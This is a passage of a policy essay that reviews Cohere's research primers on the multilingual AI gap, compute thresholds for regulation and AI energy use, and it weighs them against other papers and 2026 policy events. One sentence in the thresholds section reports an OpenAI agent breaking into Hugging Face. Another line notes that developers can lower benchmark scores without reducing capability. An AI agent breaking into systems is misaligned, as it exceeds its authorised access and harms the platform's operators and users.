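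No major jurisdiction requires such a report, according to Olofsson's *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (2026). Olofsson works on AI governance at the United Nations but wrote in a personal capacity. By her account, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a high-risk system to work equally well in the languages of the people it serves, and South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI treaty don't address the matter. General duties to test a system may still reveal some failures, but they don't require a check in each language. Existing disclosures, such as Anthropic's figures for the accuracy gap between English and several other languages, are voluntary.

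### Which languages come first

The primers don't give a budget, name a responsible agency or explain how to choose among thousands of languages. The 2025 paper puts the number of languages with easily available data at around 1,500, so a project in any other language would have to begin by collecting text or recording speech.

In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (2026), Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat who negotiated technology policy at the UN, calls it impractical to demand investment in thousands of languages, and equally impractical for every country to start its own programme. He wants governments to agree on criteria for finding the investments that would bring the most benefit to the most people.

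That standard fits badly with the 2025 paper's request for money for endangered languages. Most of these have few speakers, many of whom also speak a larger language. If the aim is to stop people being shut out of an AI-based economy, the money should go to languages like Hausa and Amharic, which have tens of millions of speakers. If the aim is to preserve cultures, there is a strong case for funding endangered languages, even though they will always have few users. The lab makes both arguments but doesn't divide a budget between them. Its best reply is that it was writing for many governments, and that a country with existing duties towards a minority language can decide where to start without a global ranking.

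The Center for Global Development, a think tank, would start with services instead of languages. It puts the most value on data that makes health or farming advice work, and on speech for people who don't write easily. Counting hours of recordings can mislead, because young men in cities are easier to record than an elderly woman in a village with a bad phone line. Language labels can also mislead, because a Rwandan mother may speak Kinyarwanda at home but use French words when she talks about her health, and the Swahili of inland Congo differs from that of the Kenyan coast. Starting with services seems a better guide than counting speakers, although someone still has to estimate how many people would use a service and what they would do without it.

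The think tank also makes an economic argument for public funding that the primers' recommendations don't include. Many developers can use the same dataset without using it up. Suppose a good Hausa dataset costs $1 million and would be worth $300,000 to each of five developers. Together they would gain $1.5 million, but none of them would pay $1 million alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay. A government or foundation could buy the dataset and give it to all five. Charities already collect data for their own use, but it may be of little use to anyone else. Jacaranda Health in Kenya, for example, adapted its service with more than a million real questions and answers about mothers' and babies' health.

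The Center for Global Development proposes a central fund that would pay people for useful local data, with speakers in different communities reviewing one another's contributions. The proposal is modeled on the fund that guaranteed a market for pneumococcal vaccines. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because a vaccine fund can count doses, while nobody has a good way to trace a better answer for a farmer back to one person's recordings in the training data. The Center acknowledges that this problem is unsolved and that its design is incomplete.

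### Who controls the data

Olofsson objects to more than the choice of languages. She argues that adding a language's data to a model doesn't include the people who speak it, and calls the belief that it does a "dataset fallacy". Communities usually have little say in how outsiders collect, label or use their language. She wants them to have decision-making power, and points to Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers whose principles include community ownership of data.

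Some of her evidence supports a more modest conclusion. Before Kenya's 2022 elections, the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove found that Facebook approved Swahili advertisements calling for ethnic violence. Proper testing in Swahili could have exposed that failure, whoever owned the data. But her broader point still holds, because somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. She cites UbuntuGuard, an African safety benchmark with test queries by 155 experts in six countries. Its results show that English-centred tests overestimate safety in African languages, and that safety training only partly carries over between languages. This is a useful contrast to the strong transfer that the Zurich researchers found.

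The lab can reply that it did more than harvest data, since volunteers led the work on their own languages as "Language Ambassadors" and the 2025 paper advises planning projects around local communities. But the lab released the results openly, and contributors can't refuse a use they dislike once the data is public. Participating in Aya therefore didn't give them the control Olofsson is asking for.

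This leads to a disagreement about openness. The Center for Global Development wants non-sensitive language data shared as widely as possible, because developers will leave out data they have to pay for. Schlaepfer wants data holders to bargain over access, which they can't do once the data is free. National archives and public broadcasters could license their collections only to developers who promise better performance and safety in the local language, and governments could attach similar conditions to contracts.

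A government could license training data on conditions and publish test questions for anyone to use. The 2025 paper asks for open test sets, but the government should still keep some questions private, because published questions tend to end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will look better than it is.

### What Cohere stands to gain

Nearly everything on the lab's list would help Cohere. Public datasets would reduce its costs, and buyers who compared models by language would pay more attention to a company that sells multilingual ones. Cohere's investor Radical Ventures promoted the first primer in the same newsletter that announced the company's $5.5 billion valuation. The recommendations are also worded in a way that is easy for developers to accept, since governments are to "encourage" them to report language coverage and none of the papers recommends a legal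 duty.

There are reasons not to make too much of Cohere's commercial interest in these requests. Its competitors could use the same public data, and computing grants for regions that lack resources would mostly go to others. Publishing results for each language could also hurt the company, since Aya Expanse did much worse than the leading commercial models on questions from local exams. Groups with no models to sell have made similar requests. The commercial interest probably shows most in what the requests leave out, such as binding rules and a way for communities to control how companies use their data.

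### What has happened since

No measure by a government or the UN can be traced to the primers. Much of their agenda predates them. *Lost in Translation* (2023), by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, made recommendations to companies, funders and governments a year before the first primer, and Peppin and colleagues cite it. The 2025 paper mentions two public programmes that were already under way: the European Commission's Common European Language Data Space, and a digital centre for indigenous languages that South Africa's government announced in 2019.

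*Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), came out a month before *The Multilingual Divide* and overlaps with it heavily. It also asks for cheaper computing and better data, but goes further on ownership, proposing that communities co-own what they help to build and that new rules protect their rights over data. It also compares three kinds of model: very broad ones with 100 or more languages, regional ones with 10 to 20, and those for a single language. Co-author Vukosi Marivate now sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, a more direct route to governments than any known for the primers.

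Schlaepfer's essay comes closest to suggesting influence. He lists technical solutions that closely match the 2025 recommendations: more datasets, more annotators from diverse backgrounds, and more computing power for multilingual research, especially on safety. He attributes them only to "researchers", so he may have drawn on the lab's paper or on the wider literature.

Other efforts have gone ahead in parallel. Olofsson reports that India's AI summit in February 2026 gave linguistic inclusion a central place, and that a fund for multilingual AI is under discussion. In March, the mobile operators' association GSMA and Zindi, a platform for data scientists, launched a contest to find safety failures in African languages and in speech that mixes languages. The results will go into a reusable test very close to what the 2025 paper recommended, but with African practitioners writing the standards.

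Cohere's own next step was the May 2026 project with Mila to test models in Quebec French, which follows up on a weakness the lab had found in Aya's French examples. The project is a research plan with no published budget or timetable, and the announcement presents it as a way to help businesses and public bodies adopt AI. Because French is one of the best-served languages, the project will do more to help people understand regional differences than to help languages with little data.

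The biggest political opportunity was the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had listed AI's linguistic implications among its topics. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), prepared for the meeting, finds that computing power, testing expertise and language data are concentrated where companies build AI, which leaves most countries dependent on systems they can't inspect or fully adapt. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, a co-chair from the company Yellow.ai asked how AI could reflect low-resource and indigenous languages instead of making everything more alike.

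According to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity*, CDT and Cornell University's Global AI Initiative made a joint submission on gaps in multilingual AI. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions later asked governments for datasets that represent neglected language communities and for transparency about training data. They also want mandatory minimum performance across demographic groups when hospitals, courts or welfare offices use AI, which is a much tougher demand than any in the primers.

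The Dialogue produced little on language. The co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September, and language appears only once in the abstract on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, in a list of AI's implications, without any commitment. Governments found more common ground on access to AI technology, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. Language could be treated as part of access, since access is worth little to people whose language a system handles badly. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are likely to seek a shared understanding of which issues should come first, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

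## The primers on compute thresholds and energy use

The lab's other two primers are about computing rather than language, and both rest on the claim that a bigger model isn't always better. In July 2024, the lab used this claim to argue against rules that single out AI models by how much computing went into them. In early 2025, the lab used the same claim to argue that developers can cut AI's energy use without giving up performance.

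### From compute to capability to risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) addressed two rules that set such thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times higher, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

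These rules assume that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The lab disputes both assumptions. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Sara Hooker, who then led the lab, makes the argument at greater length in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She reports that the best scores of small models on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

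On the second link, risk also depends on what is in a model's training data, whether the developer trained it to be safe, and where people use it. A model that searches a historical archive can do less harm than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. The lab compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

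One of the lab's examples for the first link is that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta about 15 trillion:

- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs

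Llama outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, so the link between compute and capability is loose. But neither threshold would have misclassified either model. Falcon reaches 38% of the EU's threshold and Llama 7%, so both avoid extra scrutiny. To show a misclassification, the lab would have needed a harmless model above a threshold or a dangerous one below it. The closest case in 2024 was in biology, where Hooker notes that xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the 10²³ threshold by a factor of six without appearing clearly riskier than earlier models.

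The example also shows why parameter count is a poor proxy for compute. Llama has 22.5 times fewer parameters than Falcon but used only about five times less compute, because Meta trained it on much more text. The leaderboard figures sort models by size, so they can't show how much of the small models' improvement came from longer training.

### What to count, and what to use instead

Even a regulator who accepted both links would have to decide which operations count. Some products chain several models together. Three models that each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train would individually fall below the EU's threshold, but their total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would exceed it. For a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each input through only some of its parts, the regulator would have to decide whether to count the idle parts. When one company fine-tunes another's open model, it's possible that nobody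 knows the total compute. And a model that reasons at length before it answers uses its extra compute after training, so a training threshold doesn't cover it.

Hooker also found an easy way to avoid the US order's biological threshold. If a developer kept biological data below half of the training set, the model would be subject to the general threshold instead, which is a thousand times higher.

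The lab had three proposals:

- Replace fixed thresholds with dynamic ones, such as the top few percent of models on regularly updated tests of capability, safety or risk.
- Add other criteria to compute, such as where people use a model and how many people it may affect.
- Define how to count FLOPs.

The third is the easiest to accept, and the European Commission has since done part of it. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

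Dynamic thresholds are harder to defend. Hooker suggests concentrating on the top 5–10% of models, ranked on an index of several measures. The main attraction of this rule is that it would adapt to progress without anyone revising a number. But if developers released 400 models in a year, somebody would have to score all 400 to find the top 5%, or 20 models. Because the rule is relative, it would also pick 20 whether none of the 400 were dangerous or 50 were.

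### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply to Hooker by name. They agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, with some accuracy lost at each step. They want regulators to use the threshold only to decide which models to look at more closely. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards a developer needs.

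Compute is a practical measure for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so most small companies fall below the threshold. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assume, a 10²⁵ run costs about $7 million and a 10²⁶ run about $70 million. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer may be able to lower a score without making the model much less capable.

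Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without some filter, regulators would need to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which the largest developers could afford but many startups couldn't.

This reply answers most of the lab's second link. Heim and Koessler don't propose to use compute against biased hiring software or careless use in hospitals, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. The lab acknowledges that many supporters of thresholds regard compute as an imperfect proxy. The first link is harder to answer, because a filter fails if dangerous models fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

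### The thresholds in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but California's SB 53 of September 2025 uses the same general threshold of 10²⁶. The EU kept its threshold of 10²⁵ and can now enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

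Whether 36 people are enough depends on how many models exceed the threshold. In 2024 Hooker put the number above 10²⁵ at "only a handful". Outside researchers counted more than 30 by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, or more than four for each current staff member, with 81 above 10²⁶.

All such counts rely on estimates, because the big developers usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource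 for AI research. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the statement about most Claude models is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

This supports the lab's first link far better than Llama and Falcon do, because some of these models advanced the frontier and still fall below California's threshold. The threshold may also have missed a real incident. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying on 10²⁶ alone left the incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

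McCandlish doesn't conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds, but he wants regulators to consider capabilities and the pace of AI-driven research too. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

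How long a tenfold cut would last depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year, using the most efficient models at each capability level and including improvements made after the main training run. It also cites an older estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023.

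| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10²⁶ capability to need only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold goes out of date faster than most legislatures revise a law. This strongly supports the lab's demand that thresholds move, but it doesn't settle whether they should rise or fall. Regulators should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow if they want to catch new dangers when they first appear, but lower it if they want to catch known dangers as they spread to models trained with less compute. Lowering it will give them more developers to supervise each year.

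Some of the discussion has moved to loss, the next step in Heim and Koessler's chain. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that developers set common limits based partly on loss after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Kaplan is interested but sees drawbacks. Loss after pretraining doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could end up with very different abilities.

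### Saving energy

Better algorithms make thresholds harder to set, but they also let people do the same work with less electricity. *Efficient AI* (Peppin, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to do this at each stage of a model's life. A mixture-of-experts model saves energy by using only some of its parts for each input. Developers can remove repeated or low-quality text from the training data, or train a small "student" model to imitate a larger one. When they adapt a finished model, they can update only a few of its parameters.

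Compression shrinks a model after training. Pruning removes weights that seem unnecessary, and quantization stores each weight less precisely. Quantizing a model with 8 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 16 gigabytes to 4, so it fits on cheaper hardware. Peppin and colleagues consider fitting a model onto fewer chips one of the most effective ways to save energy.

Savings are hard to verify because there is no standard way to measure them. Chips and data centres differ, and measuring tools use different methods, so their results aren't comparable. The primer's own figures have this problem. It gives an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training OpenAI's GPT-3, and 0.047 kilowatt-hours for generating 1,000 texts. Together, these suggest that generating about 27 billion texts would use as much electricity as the training did. At a billion texts a day, that would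 take 27 days, which fits the primer's claim that within weeks a popular model's use consumes more energy than its training did. But the second figure comes from tests of other models, so the 27 billion doesn't describe any real system.

Companies have since given higher figures per answer. In August 2025 Google put the median text request to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, about five times the primer's figure. At that rate, GPT-3's training energy would cover only 5.4 billion requests. Google's figure includes idle machines and data-centre overheads, and counting only the active AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025 but didn't explain what it included.

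The forecast of total demand now looks less accurate. The primer quotes the International Energy Agency's prediction that data centres could use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026. In April 2025, soon after the primer came out, the agency estimated that they had used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected them to use about 945 by 2030.

Peppin and colleagues make three recommendations: match the size of the model to the task, standardise how developers measure and report efficiency, and keep investing in more efficient models. By the primer's figures, the first could cut the energy needed to classify a million emails from about 47 kilowatt-hours, with a model that generates a text for each one, to about 2, with a model that only sorts text. In practice the second recommendation has to come first, since a buyer can't choose the more efficient model without comparable figures. The primer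 mentions a proposed energy rating for AI models, like the labels on light bulbs, but doesn't recommend that governments require one.

More efficient models won't necessarily reduce total energy use, because people may use them more. Google reported that the energy for a median Gemini request fell 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The primer's case for wider access is stronger, since a model that runs on cheap hardware is useful to a poorly funded university even if total energy use doesn't fall.

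### What size and compression do to languages

Both primers connect computing to the language gap. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, the lab warns that multilingual models need more compute for each language they add, so a single threshold may penalise developers for serving more people. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and then trains it on 10% more text in African languages, the total rises to about 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses the EU's threshold.

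This is possible, but it affects only developers already near the threshold. The lab's own Aya 101 was far below it. By the same formula, training its base model took less than 10²³ FLOPs, under a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Crossing the threshold also triggers testing and reporting duties rather than a ban, and a model that large probably should be tested in all its languages.

The more serious warning in *Efficient AI* is that compressing a model by pruning or quantization can damage the parts that handle rare patterns, including low-resource languages. The average score may barely change, because common languages dominate it. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), which Peppin and colleagues cite, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker pruned translation models for languages including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. The models kept most of their quality on common kinds of sentence but lost more on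 unusual ones. The "double bind" is that communities with little data often have little computing power too, so the people most likely to need a compressed model may speak the languages it handles worst.

Automatic tests can also miss the damage. Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere found in 2024 that quantization lowered a model's Japanese scores by 1.7% on automatic tests, but by 16% when people judged its answers to realistic requests. A good automatic score therefore isn't enough evidence that a compressed model works well, and developers who report results by language should test the compressed version that people will run. The result doesn't show that low-resource languages lose more quality, because Japanese has plenty of data.

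### How Cohere used the primers

Cohere links to both primers, without naming them, in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan. On the same page, it criticises a sole focus on model size and asks for policy focused on enabling adoption "rather than the highly speculative hazards of superintelligent machines". It also advertises Command A, a Cohere model that runs on two chips and, it says, beats leading models that need 32 or more chips when tested on business tasks.

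Cohere's submission partly agrees with the first primer. Cohere asks for the most scrutiny of high-risk uses, which follows from the lab's argument that risk depends on context. The lab also wrote that thresholds weren't "entirely without merit" and suggested ways to improve them, but the company leaves out the suggested dynamic thresholds and rules for counting FLOPs. It opposes blanket licensing and approval before release, and argues that requirements aimed at the largest models would entrench the biggest companies. Heim and Koessler share this concern but draw the opposite conclusion, because a high compute threshold exempts most small developers. None of Cohere's requests deals with the language gap.

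This doesn't show that the lab wrote the primers at Cohere's request. The company specialises in models that need relatively little computing, so a compute threshold is more likely to exempt it than the ranking by capability that its lab proposed. The lab's proposal therefore went against the company's interest, and the submission left it out.
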